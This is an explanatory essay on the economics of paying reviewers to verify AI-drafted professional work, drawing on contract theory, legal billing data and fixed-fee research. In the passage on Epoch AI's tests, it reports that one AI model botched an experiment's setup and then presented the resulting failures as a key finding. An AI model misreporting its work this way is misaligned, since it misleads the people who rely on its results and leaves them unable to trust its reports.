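# Paying for verification rather than effort when AI does the work

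## What is a buyer paying for when AI does the work?

Paying for verification means paying someone to find out whether a piece of work is correct and to fix any errors, rather than paying for the hours or pages that went into it. Buyers of professional work have rarely had to separate the two. A lawyer who spent forty hours drafting a report had necessarily read it, so a client who paid for the drafting also got a good deal of checking. When an AI system drafts the same report in minutes, the client loses that assurance, because the document can look the same whether or not anyone has gone through every line. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s in contract theory, which examines how to pay people whose conduct one cannot fully observe.

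Suppose a company is about to buy another company and wants to know what is in the other company's contracts. An AI system has drafted 1,000 short summaries, one for each important clause, such as one that ends a lease if the tenant's ownership changes. A person must approve each summary before the acquiring company relies on it. The acquiring company is the buyer, the law firm that delivers the summaries is the provider, and the person who approves them is the reviewer, who might work for the law firm or for someone else.

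The invoice probably shows a single price, but it covers producing the summaries, checking them, and answering for them, which means bearing the cost if one turns out to be wrong after the deal has closed. The AI now does most of the producing, at very little cost. Someone can check the summaries without answering for them, or the reverse. An insurer could answer for all 1,000 without reading any, while a freelance paralegal could check every one carefully but have no money to cover a single mistake. A partner's signature might indicate a check, a promise to pay for mistakes, or neither.

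Verification here means the effort a reviewer spends checking whether an output is correct and fixing it if it isn't. Rubber-stamping means approving an output without that effort. Paying for verification is difficult mostly because, when the AI's draft of a summary was already correct, the verified and rubber-stamped versions are identical.

### What a check is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that checking an item costs the reviewer $2, or about two minutes at $60 an hour, and always finds and corrects any error. An uncaught error costs the buyer $500. Let p be the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them.

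Without a check, the buyer expects to lose p × $500 on each summary, where p is the chance that the summary is wrong. A check costs $2 and removes that loss, so it is worth paying for when p is above 0.4%, or one wrong summary in 250. The totals for the whole job are below.

| Error rate p | Wrong summaries in 1,000 | Expected loss if nobody checks | Cost of checking all 1,000 | Gain from checking |
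|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | $25,000 | $2,000 | $23,000 |
| 1% | 10 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| 0.4% | 4 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| 0.1% | 1 | $500 | $2,000 | −$1,500 |

If the AI is accurate enough, as in the last row, checking everything wastes money and a buyer is sensible to skip it. But an error rate of 0.4% is a demanding standard. An AI that gets 99 summaries in 100 right doesn't meet it, and at that accuracy a full check costs $2,000 and prevents $5,000 in losses.

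The threshold is the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error. If an uncaught error cost only $50, the buyer should tolerate an error rate of up to 4%. The same holds if errors still cost $500 but each check costs $20. Real checks also miss some errors. A reviewer who catches four errors in five saves the buyer an average of $400 per wrong item instead of $500, which raises the threshold to 0.5%. The error rate p can also vary between items. If the AI is reliable on payment dates but unreliable on termination rights, the buyer should apply the rule to each kind of clause separately. The simple version, with one p and a perfect check, is enough to show where contracts go wrong.

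### Why the buyer cannot simply order a check

Suppose p is 5% and the buyer pays $2, the cost of checking one summary, for every summary the reviewer approves. A careful reviewer collects $2,000 for 1,000 summaries and breaks even. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 in an afternoon without reading them also collects $2,000, and nearly all of it is profit. The buyer then pays the $2,000 and still bears $25,000 in errors, which is worse than hiring no reviewer.

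Economists call it moral hazard, or hidden effort, when a buyer can see the result but not how much care went into it. The standard treatment is Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). In his model, a worker (the "agent") chooses how hard to work, effort and luck together determine the outcome, and the employer (the "principal") sees only the outcome. If the employer could also see the effort, the contract could specify the required effort and punish anything less. Because the employer can't, pay has to depend on something visible that effort influences. Luck influences it too, so the worker bears some risk they can't control.

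That risk is costly in Holmstrom's model because the worker dislikes it. A reviewer who did not mind risk could accept a generous fee up front and bear the whole loss, paying the buyer $500 for every error that slips through. It would then be in the reviewer's own interest to check whenever p was above 0.4%, and the buyer would not need to watch. A reviewer who does mind risk will want extra money to take that contract, so the buyer may prefer to offer a weaker incentive and accept less careful work.

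A simpler obstacle, and probably the bigger one for the 1,000 summaries, is that the reviewer may be unable to pay the penalty. At an error rate of 5%, a reviewer on that contract who approved every summary without checking would owe $25,000, and a freelancer who has just earned a few thousand dollars may not have it. Limited liability means that a worker's pay cannot fall below zero and a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Holmstrom mentions it only in passing, noting that the agent's wealth sets a lower limit on pay, but it weakens the contract's penalty, because a freelancer who has $2,000 can lose at most $2,000 even if the contract sets the penalty at $25,000.

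Holmstrom's main result, which economists now call the informativeness principle, is that the buyer should tie pay to a signal to the extent that it reveals effort. A signal is anything both sides can observe besides the final outcome, such as a supervisor's report, a log file, or the cause of a breakdown. If a signal adds information about effort beyond what the outcome already shows, some contract that uses it makes both parties better off. Otherwise, using it only makes pay more random.

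His own illustration is a machine repairman. The harder the repairman works, the longer the machine tends to run before it breaks, so it makes sense to pay by how long it runs. If the machine can also fail because of a part the repairman doesn't control, and nobody can tell which part failed, pay has to depend on running time alone. If someone can tell, the repairman should get more for the same running time when the failure was outside their control than when it was in a part they were supposed to look after. This is because how much one can infer about the repairman from the running time depends on which part failed.

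In the contract review, a signature alone is no evidence of checking, because careful reviewers and rubber-stampers both sign. A buyer who pays on signature therefore pays both alike. Hours are slightly better evidence, though a reviewer can log hours without reading, and hourly billing is harder to justify now that the AI does the drafting. A list of corrections is better still, since somebody who has fixed 47 real errors must have read at least some of the contracts. A correct final summary is weak evidence of a check when the draft was probably correct anyway, even though correctness seems the obvious thing to pay for.

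*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, a later paper on the same result, reports that economists regard the principle as the most robust result in the moral hazard literature. But Holmstrom's proof that any informative signal has some value, however noisy, assumes the signal is free to collect and to write into the contract. The proof also doesn't show how much the signal is worth. Evidence about a reviewer's effort is rarely free. For example, having a second person repeat the whole review would reveal a lot but cost another $2,000.

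He suggests two ways to economize. The buyer can investigate only when the outcome is bad enough, or can decide at random whether to investigate. He adds in a footnote that if an investigation reveals effort exactly, and the contract allows heavy penalties, an arbitrarily small chance of investigation is enough to keep the worker honest. The reviewer saves $2,000 by skipping the job, so if the buyer investigates one job in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed $200,000 before skipping loses money on average. Almost no individual reviewer could pay that. If the most the reviewer can lose is the $2,000 fee, then even certain detection only makes checking and not checking equally attractive. To get someone with little to lose to do the check, the buyer has to offer more than the check costs, so that the worker loses money by skipping it.

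### Why the problem grows as AI improves

Auditors and building inspectors have always been able to sign off without looking, but AI increases the share of the bill that goes to checking. Suppose drafting a summary costs five cents, so that producing all 1,000 costs $50, while checking them costs $2,000. About 98% of the money then goes to checking, which the buyer cannot see. Halving the drafting cost again would save $25.

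Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of doing work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. In their model, the cost to automate a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. Verification depends on people, who read at a limited speed, take years to become expert, and often have to wait to learn whether a judgment was right. Because the model gives the economy a fixed budget of human time, verification cannot expand the way computation does. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people have the capacity to check, which Catalini and colleagues call the measurability gap, therefore keeps widening. However fast output grows, the capacity to verify it limits the value anyone can safely get from it.

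Catalini and colleagues also give two reasons why people's capacity to check AI's work may shrink. People learn to judge work by first doing the routine version of it, so when AI takes over the routine work, fewer juniors become reviewers. Existing experts are also turning what they know into training data for the systems they are supposed to check. Early adoption fits this argument fairly well. Chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first, and Catalini and colleagues point out that a person can tell within seconds whether any of these is good.

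This is theory, and the widening follows from the shapes the model gives the two curves. Nobody can use it to predict how fast the $2 will fall in contract review, or whether it will fall at all. In some kinds of work, checking has become very cheap. For example, a programmer with good automated tests can check a code change without reading it closely. Much of Catalini and colleagues' advice to companies is to invest in improving verification. Their claim is about how fast it improves relative to automation, which is at least plausible for work like the clause summaries, where somebody has to read the original and decide whether the summary is fair to it.

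They are more skeptical of having another AI do the checking. Systems with similar training tend to have similar blind spots, so the checker may miss the same errors the drafter makes, leaving the buyer more confident but no safer.

Catalini and colleagues also argue that as verification gets scarce relative to output, firms find it privately rational to deploy work that nobody has verified. If p has dropped below the 0.4% threshold, leaving the work unchecked is fine for everyone. But that threshold counts the whole $500 loss as the buyer's. If the buyer bears only $100 of it and the rest falls on others (a tenant, a lender, the employees of the firm it is buying), the buyer's own threshold rises to 2%. With p at 1%, the buyer then saves $2 by skipping a check and expects to lose $1, while the expected loss to everyone together is $5. Catalini and colleagues are worried about this second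 case, where those who deploy unverified work keep the savings and others share the damage.

### How often the work falls short

Whether a buyer is above or below the threshold depends on p, for which there is no general figure. There is good recent evidence on a related question, how often AI work meets a professional standard. The research group Epoch AI gives AI models tasks that its own staff do and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. In November 2026 it tested six models, including the two at the top of its index of general AI capability, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard.

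A round in October had used slightly older models on 11 tasks. These ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models scored 65% on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of items on the grading rubric that the output satisfied. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. If a human had submitted work that scored any lower, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back.

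One example shows the difficulty a reviewer faces. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who had only the write-up would have taken this for a real result, because the mistake was visible only in the experiment's setup.

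Epoch's score is not an estimate of p. It reflects one organization's tasks and standards, and it counts rubric items within a large piece of work, whereas p counts whole outputs that are wrong. Epoch also found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, and summarizing a clause is fairly well defined. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a measure closer to what a client would ask about, based on human evaluators' comparisons of AI work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. The best system, which used the older Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from a best of 2.5% at the benchmark's release, so these numbers go out of date quickly. Still, an AI would have to be right 99.6% of the time before the buyer in the example could stop checking, and neither test gives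 much reason to assume that it is.

A high p does not always call for a careful check, either. Epoch dropped one simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and it has partly automated that step in its daily work. That success rate is presumably well below 99.6%, but an editor can spot a bad chart at a glance and ask for another, so an error does little harm.

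The buyer of the clause summaries doesn't have that advantage, and may have trouble even telling which side of the threshold the job is on. Suppose a reviewer carefully checks 100 of the summaries, for $200, and finds no errors. If p were exactly 0.4%, that would happen about two times in three, so the clean sample is only weak evidence that p is lower. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.4%, the buyer needs roughly 750 checked summaries without an error. Those checks cost $1,500, three-quarters of the price of checking everything.

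## What happens to hourly fees when AI does most of the hours?

When people did all the work, it was reasonable to pay by the hour. Suppose a paralegal took ten minutes to read a clause and summarize it. The 1,000 summaries then took about 167 hours and cost $10,000 at $60 an hour. The buyer couldn't watch the paralegal, but the finished summaries were evidence for the invoice because somebody must have spent time writing them. A buyer who had done a few deals also knew roughly how long such a job takes, so an invoice for 400 hours would have looked padded and one for 20 would have suggested careless work. Hourly pay also protected the provider from losing money if the contracts turned out longer than expected.

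Once AI drafts the summaries, the buyer can no longer tell from the finished work how many hours the reviewer spent. A reviewer who checks all 1,000 summaries spends about 33 hours, while one who approves them all unread spends perhaps four. If both bill for 33 hours, the buyer has no easy way to tell which invoice is false.

### How much weight hours deserve

*Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI* (Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos, 2026) applies the informativeness principle to consulting firms to work out when a client should pay by the hour. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos disclose ties to the consulting firm Accenture. They held informal, confidential discussions with three of its senior executives, its public practices are among those they analyze, and it made a gift to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Brynjolfsson works. They say the gift was general support and that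 Accenture neither commissioned the paper nor had a right to review it. The formula below follows from the model's assumptions regardless of who funds the lab, but the connection could matter for the choice of examples because Accenture sells AI agents of the kind whose pricing the paper discusses.

In their model, the best contract depends on two features of the job. Outcome observability is how precisely the client can measure the results and trace them to the consultant's work. Input cost observability is how well the client can see what the work actually cost the consultant.

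The client can't see the consultant's effort, only two noisy signals of it: the outcome, and the hours or costs that the consultant reports. Pay consists of a fixed sum, plus a rate on the outcome, plus a rate on reported inputs. As in Holmstrom's model, the consultant dislikes risk. Since either rate motivates effort equally well, the client should split the incentive between them in whatever way exposes the consultant to the least risk. That gives the rule:

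weight on outcomes ÷ weight on inputs = noise in the cost signal ÷ noise in the outcome signal

Noise here means variance, so a signal with twice the standard deviation has four times the noise and gets a quarter of the weight. The noisier signal still gets some weight because the random errors in the two signals partly cancel out.

In the model, the effort the consultant makes under the best contract is 1 ÷ (1 + rk × N) of what the client would choose if it could observe effort directly. N is the noise left after combining the two signals (their variances multiplied together, then divided by their sum), r measures how much the consultant dislikes risk, and k measures how quickly extra effort gets harder for the consultant. The table uses invented numbers, with r × k set at 0.1.

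| Situation | Spread of hours signal | Spread of outcome signal | Share of incentive on hours | Share on outcomes | Effort bought, as a share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 1 | 3 | 90% | 10% | 92% |
| AI does some of it, out of the client's sight | 3 | 3 | 50% | 50% | 69% |
| AI does most of it, out of the client's sight | 6 | 3 | 20% | 80% | 58% |

The weight shifts to outcomes because hours have become a worse signal, even though the client can't see outcomes any better than before. Nothing has replaced the lost information, so even the best contract gets the client less effort. A client who kept the old 90/10 split in the last row would do much worse, getting at most 25% of the ideal.

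Better measurement of outcomes would help only up to a point. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos split outcome noise into measurement error and attribution risk, which is the chance that something other than the consultant's work caused the result. An AI agent running inside the client's own systems can log its results continuously, which reduces measurement error but not attribution risk. Suppose that in the last row attribution accounts for 4 of the 9 units of outcome variance. Perfect measurement then raises the share on outcomes to at most 90% and the effort bought to at most 74%. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos contrast a fraud-detection agent, whose accuracy the client can test against known cases, with strategy advice, whose effects are mixed up with everything else the client is doing. In the contract review, the buyer may know exactly how much it lost on a lease and still not know whether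 the summary was wrong or the seller left an amendment out of the file.

### Five ways to charge

Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos place five common forms of pricing on a map with the two kinds of observability as its axes.

| Pricing form | What the client pays | Can the client see results? | Can the client see costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | Hours times a rate | Poorly | Well |
| Project-based | A fixed fee for a defined piece of work | Well | Well |
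| Access-based | A flat retainer for being available | Poorly | Poorly |
| Outcome-based | A fee tied to a measured result | Well | Poorly |
| Hybrid | A base fee plus payments tied to inputs, results or both | Partly | Partly |

When a consulting firm uses AI internally, the client sees the same slides and reports but can no longer see what they cost to make, so the best contract moves toward a retainer or a hybrid. When the firm instead installs an AI agent at the client's company, the results become easier to measure, so the best contract moves toward outcome-based pay.

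The clause summaries come close to the access-based row because the buyer can't see how much of the work a person did, and the results are slow to appear. Suppose nobody checked, ten summaries are wrong, and each error has a one-in-ten chance of coming to light within a year. About one time in three, no error surfaces that year, and a reviewer who approved the summaries without checking looks as good as a careful one. For a job like this, the model's best contract is close to a flat fee, but in the model a flat fee alone buys no effort. A retainer suits an adviser whom the client calls with questions, but it is a poor way to pay for checking. A buyer in this position needs a better signal of effort than hours or results.

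The model leaves out deliberate overbilling, which matters a great deal for checking. It treats the error in reported hours as random, so a consultant is as likely to understate them as to overstate them. But a reviewer who bills 33 hours for four hours of clicking deliberately overstates the hours because the contract pays for them. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos say the match between their predictions and how firms now charge suggests the framework is plausible, but they don't claim to have tested it.

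### When visible effort stops meaning anything

The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that an act that takes effort can reveal ability if it takes able people less effort. A carefully written job application works this way because a good programmer who has understood the job can write a specific proposal faster than a weak programmer can. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested what happens to this signal when AI makes the writing nearly effortless.

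The study used records from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post small jobs and freelancers send a price and a short written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024, before and after ChatGPT's release. A language model scored proposals on nine questions, such as whether the applicant seemed to have read the details of the post. Click records showed how long each applicant took to apply after opening the post.

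Before ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, employers valued a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring as much as a price cut of about $26. People who spent longer on a proposal wrote a more tailored one, even when compared with their own other proposals. Time spent also predicted whether the person hired would finish the job with a five-star rating. After March 2024, the value of the higher score was down to about $15. Average scores had risen from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, while average time spent had fallen from about 88 seconds to 65. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, more time was associated with a lower score, perhaps because people's edits made the text match the job less closely than the tool's draft did.

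Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market as if written proposals carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, partly because able workers tended to charge more and could no longer show why. The real market hasn't reached that extreme, since employers still gave tailored proposals some weight.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025, *Signaling in the Age of AI*) studied the same platform over eight months of 2023, around the launch of the AI tool, and found a similar drop. The correlation between a tailored cover letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and it fell further among employers with recent hiring experience. Employers instead relied more on applicants' past record on the platform, and the correlation between that record and replies rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages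 or job completion, though they call this result preliminary.

Both papers are about choosing whom to hire for small jobs, which is quite different from deciding what to pay a law firm. But they show that buyers discounted a sign of effort within months of it becoming easy to fake, without being told which letters AI had written. The shift toward reputation also favors established providers over newcomers, however carefully the newcomers work.

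### What lawyers and accountants now charge

US lawyers who bill by the hour can't charge for the hours that AI saved, according to Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. A lawyer who spends 15 minutes giving an AI tool the information for a pleading may bill for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours that drafting would once have taken. The ABA had already told lawyers in 1993 not to bill a second time for hours they saved by reusing old work. Opinion 512 also warns that a flat fee may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much quicker and the lawyer charges the same as before. The ABA is the main professional body for US lawyers, but its opinions are advisory, and each state has its own binding rules.

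A lawyer who follows the opinion bills about $15 for setting up the AI and $2,000 for checking the clause summaries, instead of $10,000 for writing them. Hourly billing then pays almost entirely for verification, at least on paper, but the firm loses about 80% of its revenue on the job. In a report on small firms, Clio, which sells practice-management software to law firms, warns that a firm that bills one hour where it used to bill five gives its client an 80% discount, according to Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*.

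Some large firms are moving away from hourly billing for this reason. In November 2026 Baker McKenzie, eighth in the Am Law 100 ranking of US law firms, said it had begun charging clients on a value-based model by default instead of by the hour. *WSJ* (Speck 2026), a blog post on the Wall Street Journal's story, quotes the firm's global chair, Sunny Mann, as saying, "The hourly rate isn't the right metric." A week later the head of its Australian practice told Doraisamy (2026), in *Bakers' Aussie head on why hourly billing*, that using alternative fees more was an opportunity to work with clients in new ways. Accounting and consulting firms are making similar changes. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos cite PwC's plans to sell some tax and consulting services as AI tools, charged by subscription or usage, and McKinsey's statement in November 2025 that about a quarter of its fees depend on outcomes.

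Two reports from October 2026 seem to disagree about what is happening to hours. According to The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026), Clio finds that AI is raising billable hours, while Everlaw finds that companies are using AI to cut their use of outside lawyers. In Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026), the average lawyer recorded 28% of the working day as billable in 2016 and 39% in 2025, and Clio projects 42% for 2026, or about 3.4 hours of an eight-hour day. Firms using Clio's AI also earned 8.1% more per responsible lawyer than comparable firms without it. Everlaw, which sells software for searching documents in litigation, surveyed 300 US in-house lawyers with Wakefield Research. Its *In-House Innovation Report* (2026) found that 86% of their teams use generative AI, up from 52% a year earlier, and that this is already affecting how much work they send out.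 In *New Research*, Everlaw's own account of the survey, Pasternak (2026) adds that law firms are passing some of their AI savings on to clients.

These findings can both be true. Lawyers can fill more of the day with billable work while clients keep the simpler jobs in-house. Clio's figure would rise if AI took over unbilled administration, and it would also rise with demand. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) describes an unprecedented surge in demand for legal work. So Clio's numbers don't establish that AI is making jobs take longer or that firms are padding their bills. Both companies sell AI tools to the people they report on, Clio to firms that want more revenue and Everlaw to legal departments that want lower bills. Each found good news for its own customers, which is a reason to trust Clio's billing records more than either company's account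 of what AI caused.

Hourly billing still accounts for 90% of legal spending, according to Thomson Reuters. Ambrogi (2026), in *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds*, describes billing data from 8am, which sells payment software to law firms. Among small and midsized firms, those that bill only by the hour outnumber those that charge only flat fees by nearly five to one, and flat fees became less common over the past year. Law360 cites Clio data showing that 86% of solo lawyers and 78% of small firms had made no pricing changes in response to AI, while more than half of the largest firms had. In July 2025, 90% of the legal professionals in an Everlaw survey expected AI to reshape billing within two years. More than half of that time has passed, and the prediction looks about right for big firms but much too fast for small ones.

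Britain and Ireland are further along in the move to fixed fees. Clio's *Legal AI Use Is Widespread in UK&I, But Integration Challenges Remain* (2026) reports that fixed fees cover 53% of matters there and hourly billing 32%. In the same report, 81% of firms say they tell clients about AI use at least occasionally, but only 7% of clients recall their lawyer volunteering it. A 2025 survey of corporate legal departments, described in Xira's *Stat(s) Of The Week*, found that 59% did not know whether their law firms were using generative AI on their matters. A client who doesn't know that AI wrote a draft won't know to ask whether the billed hours went into writing or checking it, and may assume that the lawyer wrote it and therefore read all of it.

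### The case for keeping hours

One advantage of an honestly billed hourly contract is that the reviewer gains nothing by skipping the checks. A reviewer who approves summaries without checking them and truthfully bills four hours collects $240, compared with $2,000 under a payment per approved summary. The table compares what three reviewers earn at two billing rates, after subtracting the cost of their time at $60 an hour.

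| What the reviewer does | Profit at $60 an hour | Profit at $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Checks everything, bills 33 hours | $0 | $1,000 |
| Approves everything unread, bills 4 hours | $0 | $120 |
| Approves everything unread, bills 33 hours | $1,760 | $2,760 |

At $60 an hour, which only covers the reviewer's cost, an honest reviewer makes no profit whether they do the checks or skip them, so the buyer depends on their professional pride. A rate above cost, such as $90, makes honest checking profitable. It also rewards checking slowly and checking work that is too accurate to need it. A reviewer who takes four minutes over each summary instead of two doubles their profit without finding any more errors. That waste may be worth accepting, because at an error rate of 5% an unchecked job costs the buyer $25,000 in expected losses, while a reviewer who takes twice as long as necessary adds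 $3,000 to the bill.

Lying about hours, the last row of the table, pays better than anything else in it, and raising the rate to encourage honest checking makes the lie more profitable too. Before AI, a reviewer who wanted to bill 167 hours for writing summaries had to produce 1,000 summaries, which took most of that time anyway. Now the AI produces them, and the client has to take the reviewer's word for the hours. The risk of losing their licenses probably keeps most lawyers from inventing whole days, but rounding up the time spent on a tedious review is much harder to detect.

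Hours that a computer records are better evidence than hours a reviewer reports. Freelancer.com logged how long applicants spent between generating an AI cover letter and sending it. Most sent the draft with little or no editing. Cui and colleagues found that when the same person spent one standard deviation longer editing a draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. People may have spent longer on the jobs that suited them best, so the editing itself may explain only part of the increase. But employers couldn't see the editing time, so they must have responded to something in the finished letter or in the match between person and job.

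This suggests a way to keep hourly pay that the pricing map doesn't consider. If AI does the drafting and the review software records the time a person spends on each summary, the hours on the invoice are mostly checking, and they could be a less noisy signal of it than a paralegal's timesheet was. In the earlier numerical case, cutting the spread of the hours signal from 6 to 2 would put 69% of the incentive back on hours and raise the effort bought from 58% to 78% of the ideal.

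The editing times were informative, though, when nobody's pay depended on them. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos warn that people who know their pay depends on a system's measurements of them may try to improve the measurements instead of doing the job. For example, a reviewer paid by the logged minute can open a summary, answer email for two minutes, and press approve.

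## Do fixed fees and payment by results buy more checking?

A fixed fee ends the argument about hours because the price doesn't depend on what the work costs to produce. Suppose the buyer offers the law firm $3,000 for 1,000 checked summaries. The firm keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so it gains $2 for every summary it approves without reading. At an error rate of 5%, the firm's choice looks like this.

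| What the provider does | Provider's profit | Buyer's expected loss from errors |
|---|---|---|
| Checks all 1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Checks 500 | $2,000 | $12,500 |
| Checks none | $3,000 | $25,000 |

Under hourly billing, a reviewer has to bill for hours they didn't work to profit much from skipping checks. Here the invoice is the same in every row, and the only false statement is the approval.

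A fixed fee does reward a firm for checking more efficiently. Software that puts each summary next to its source clause might cut the time per check from two minutes to one. A firm on the $3,000 fee would gain $1,000 by buying it, while a firm billing $90 an hour would lose half its profit on the job. But the firm on the fixed fee would gain even more by not checking.

In their pricing map, Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos assign the fixed fee to jobs where a satisfactory deliverable shows that the consultant made an adequate effort. A correct summary no longer shows adequate effort if an AI drafted it.

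### What fixed prices are good at

The classic economic account of fixed prices, Bajari and Tadelis's *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001), draws on the construction industry. It compares fixed prices with cost-plus contracts, which reimburse the contractor's costs and add a fee. Hourly billing is close to cost-plus. A fixed price makes the contractor economize, but if the plans turn out to be incomplete, the two sides have to renegotiate. Under cost-plus, the contractor does the extra work and bills for it.

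Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, give a simplified version of the model, from which a rule follows. For a given set of plans, the buyer should choose a fixed price when

cost saving from a fixed price > chance that the plans have a gap × extra value lost by renegotiating

If a fixed price saves $1,000 and renegotiating would cost $5,000, the fixed price is better than cost-plus as long as the chance of a gap in the plans is below 20%. Complete plans cost more to write for complex projects, so their plans tend to have more gaps and cost-plus suits them better.

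Bajari and colleagues looked for this pattern in 4,087 private building contracts awarded in Northern California between 1995 and 2000. Owners negotiated 43% of them directly with a contractor and put 18% out to open bidding. Larger and more complicated projects were more likely to be negotiated. The study uses negotiation as a sign of cost-plus pricing, since contractors can't sensibly bid against each other on a contract that reimburses their costs. It is mostly descriptive and doesn't measure how well the buildings turned out. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis's *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, a separate study of highway paving, estimates that adapting contracts after work had started cost about 10% of the winning bid on average.

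By this rule, the clause summaries are a good candidate for a fixed fee, because 1,000 summaries of a given length are easy to specify. But the model assumes that a contractor who follows complete plans delivers the full value. It leaves out contractors who only appear to follow the plans, which is the problem with checking. A buyer can write "check each summary against the contract" in the plans and still not know whether anybody did.

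Bajari and colleagues also point out that a contractor who spots a flaw in the plans has a reason to keep quiet, bid low and make the money back on later changes. A law firm on a fixed fee might notice that the seller's files refer to lease amendments that nobody has supplied, but asking for them would mean more work for the same fee.

They also cite a 1986 survey of buyers and contractors on 36 building projects, which found that fixed-price contracts gave less incentive for quality than cost-plus contracts. They explain this with a theory of what happens when one worker has several tasks.

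### Paying for what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the argument over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics said teachers would drop whatever the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and good writing. In the model, a worker divides a single stock of attention among tasks and puts each extra hour where it pays most. The worker will therefore do two tasks only if an extra hour earns the same at both. If the employer can't measure one of them, an extra hour there earns nothing, so any extra pay for the measured task will lead the worker to abandon the unmeasured one.

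Their example is a home remodeling contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract in the model pays a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time. This is true even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, whereas in Holmstrom's 1979 model incentives were weak because the worker disliked uncertain pay.

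A deadline bonus on the clause review would do similar damage. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each summary gets through 240 in an eight-hour day. To earn a bonus for next-day delivery, a firm must either assign five reviewers or approve most of the summaries unread.

This result does not support fixed fees. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor receives a fixed *wage* and is assumed to be willing to do some work without any incentive, perhaps even to enjoy it. The homeowner only has to avoid distracting the contractor from doing it well. A salaried paralegal with time set aside for the review might fit that description, since skipping a summary earns the paralegal nothing. A law firm on a fixed fee, however, pays $2 in wages for every check and keeps the $2 if it skips one, so it has an incentive to neglect the unmeasured task even if the contract contains no bonus.

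Some evidence on how companies pay people fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that electronics companies were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents on commission, where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food chains typically gave managers of company-owned restaurants no bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees running near-identical restaurants kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. In the theory, the manager's pay has to be flat because the chain owns the restaurant's long-term value, which a manager chasing this year's sales could reduce.

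Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones. In the contract review, the buyer could pay for drafting by the summary and pay someone else a wage for checking, with no reward for volume or speed.

### When fixed-price work turned out better

The best evidence that fixed fees need not lower quality comes from software. In *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality*, Gopal and Koka (2010) studied 100 projects that a leading Indian company had completed for clients abroad. Quality was higher on fixed-price projects than on those charged by time and materials. They argue that the company put better-trained people on fixed-price work because it bore the risk if that work went wrong. Higher quality was associated with higher profit margins only on the fixed-price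 projects.

All the projects came from one company, and nobody assigned the contracts at random. *Contracts in Offshore Software Development* (Gopal et al., 2003) had found in 93 projects from a leading Indian vendor that the choice of contract depended on project characteristics, including how uncertain the requirements were. If clear, predictable projects get fixed prices, they may have fewer defects for that reason alone. Still, the result contradicts the simple prediction that a provider on a fixed fee will cut quality. This is probably because the client sends back software that crashes in testing, and a vendor on a fixed price has to repair it at its own expense, so it is cheaper to do the work properly the first time.

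A wrong clause summary doesn't crash as faulty software can, so errors are harder to notice. If the buyer has a one-in-ten chance of noticing an error within a year, the firm will rarely have to redo its work, and having to redo faulty work seems to be what made fixed fees effective for software.

A buyer who switches to a fixed fee may not be able to rely on a good long-term relationship with the vendor to ensure proper checking. Gopal and Koka (2009), in *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, studied 105 software projects to see what trust, flexibility and the expectation of future work added to the formal contract. These raised quality only on time-and-materials projects, where the client bore more of the risk. On fixed-price projects, they raised the vendor's profit.

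AI complicates the choice further because it changes costs quickly. *AI reshaping deal contours between IT firms, clients* (Bardi, 2025) reports that big clients of Indian software companies were considering paying for time and materials, at least before committing to a fixed price. They had noticed that AI lets a vendor do the work faster with fewer people, and a fixed price would leave those savings with the vendor. Legal clients who push for fixed fees want to stop paying for hours that AI has eliminated. Both groups seem mostly concerned with who keeps the savings, and neither form of pricing ensures that the provider spends any of them on checking.

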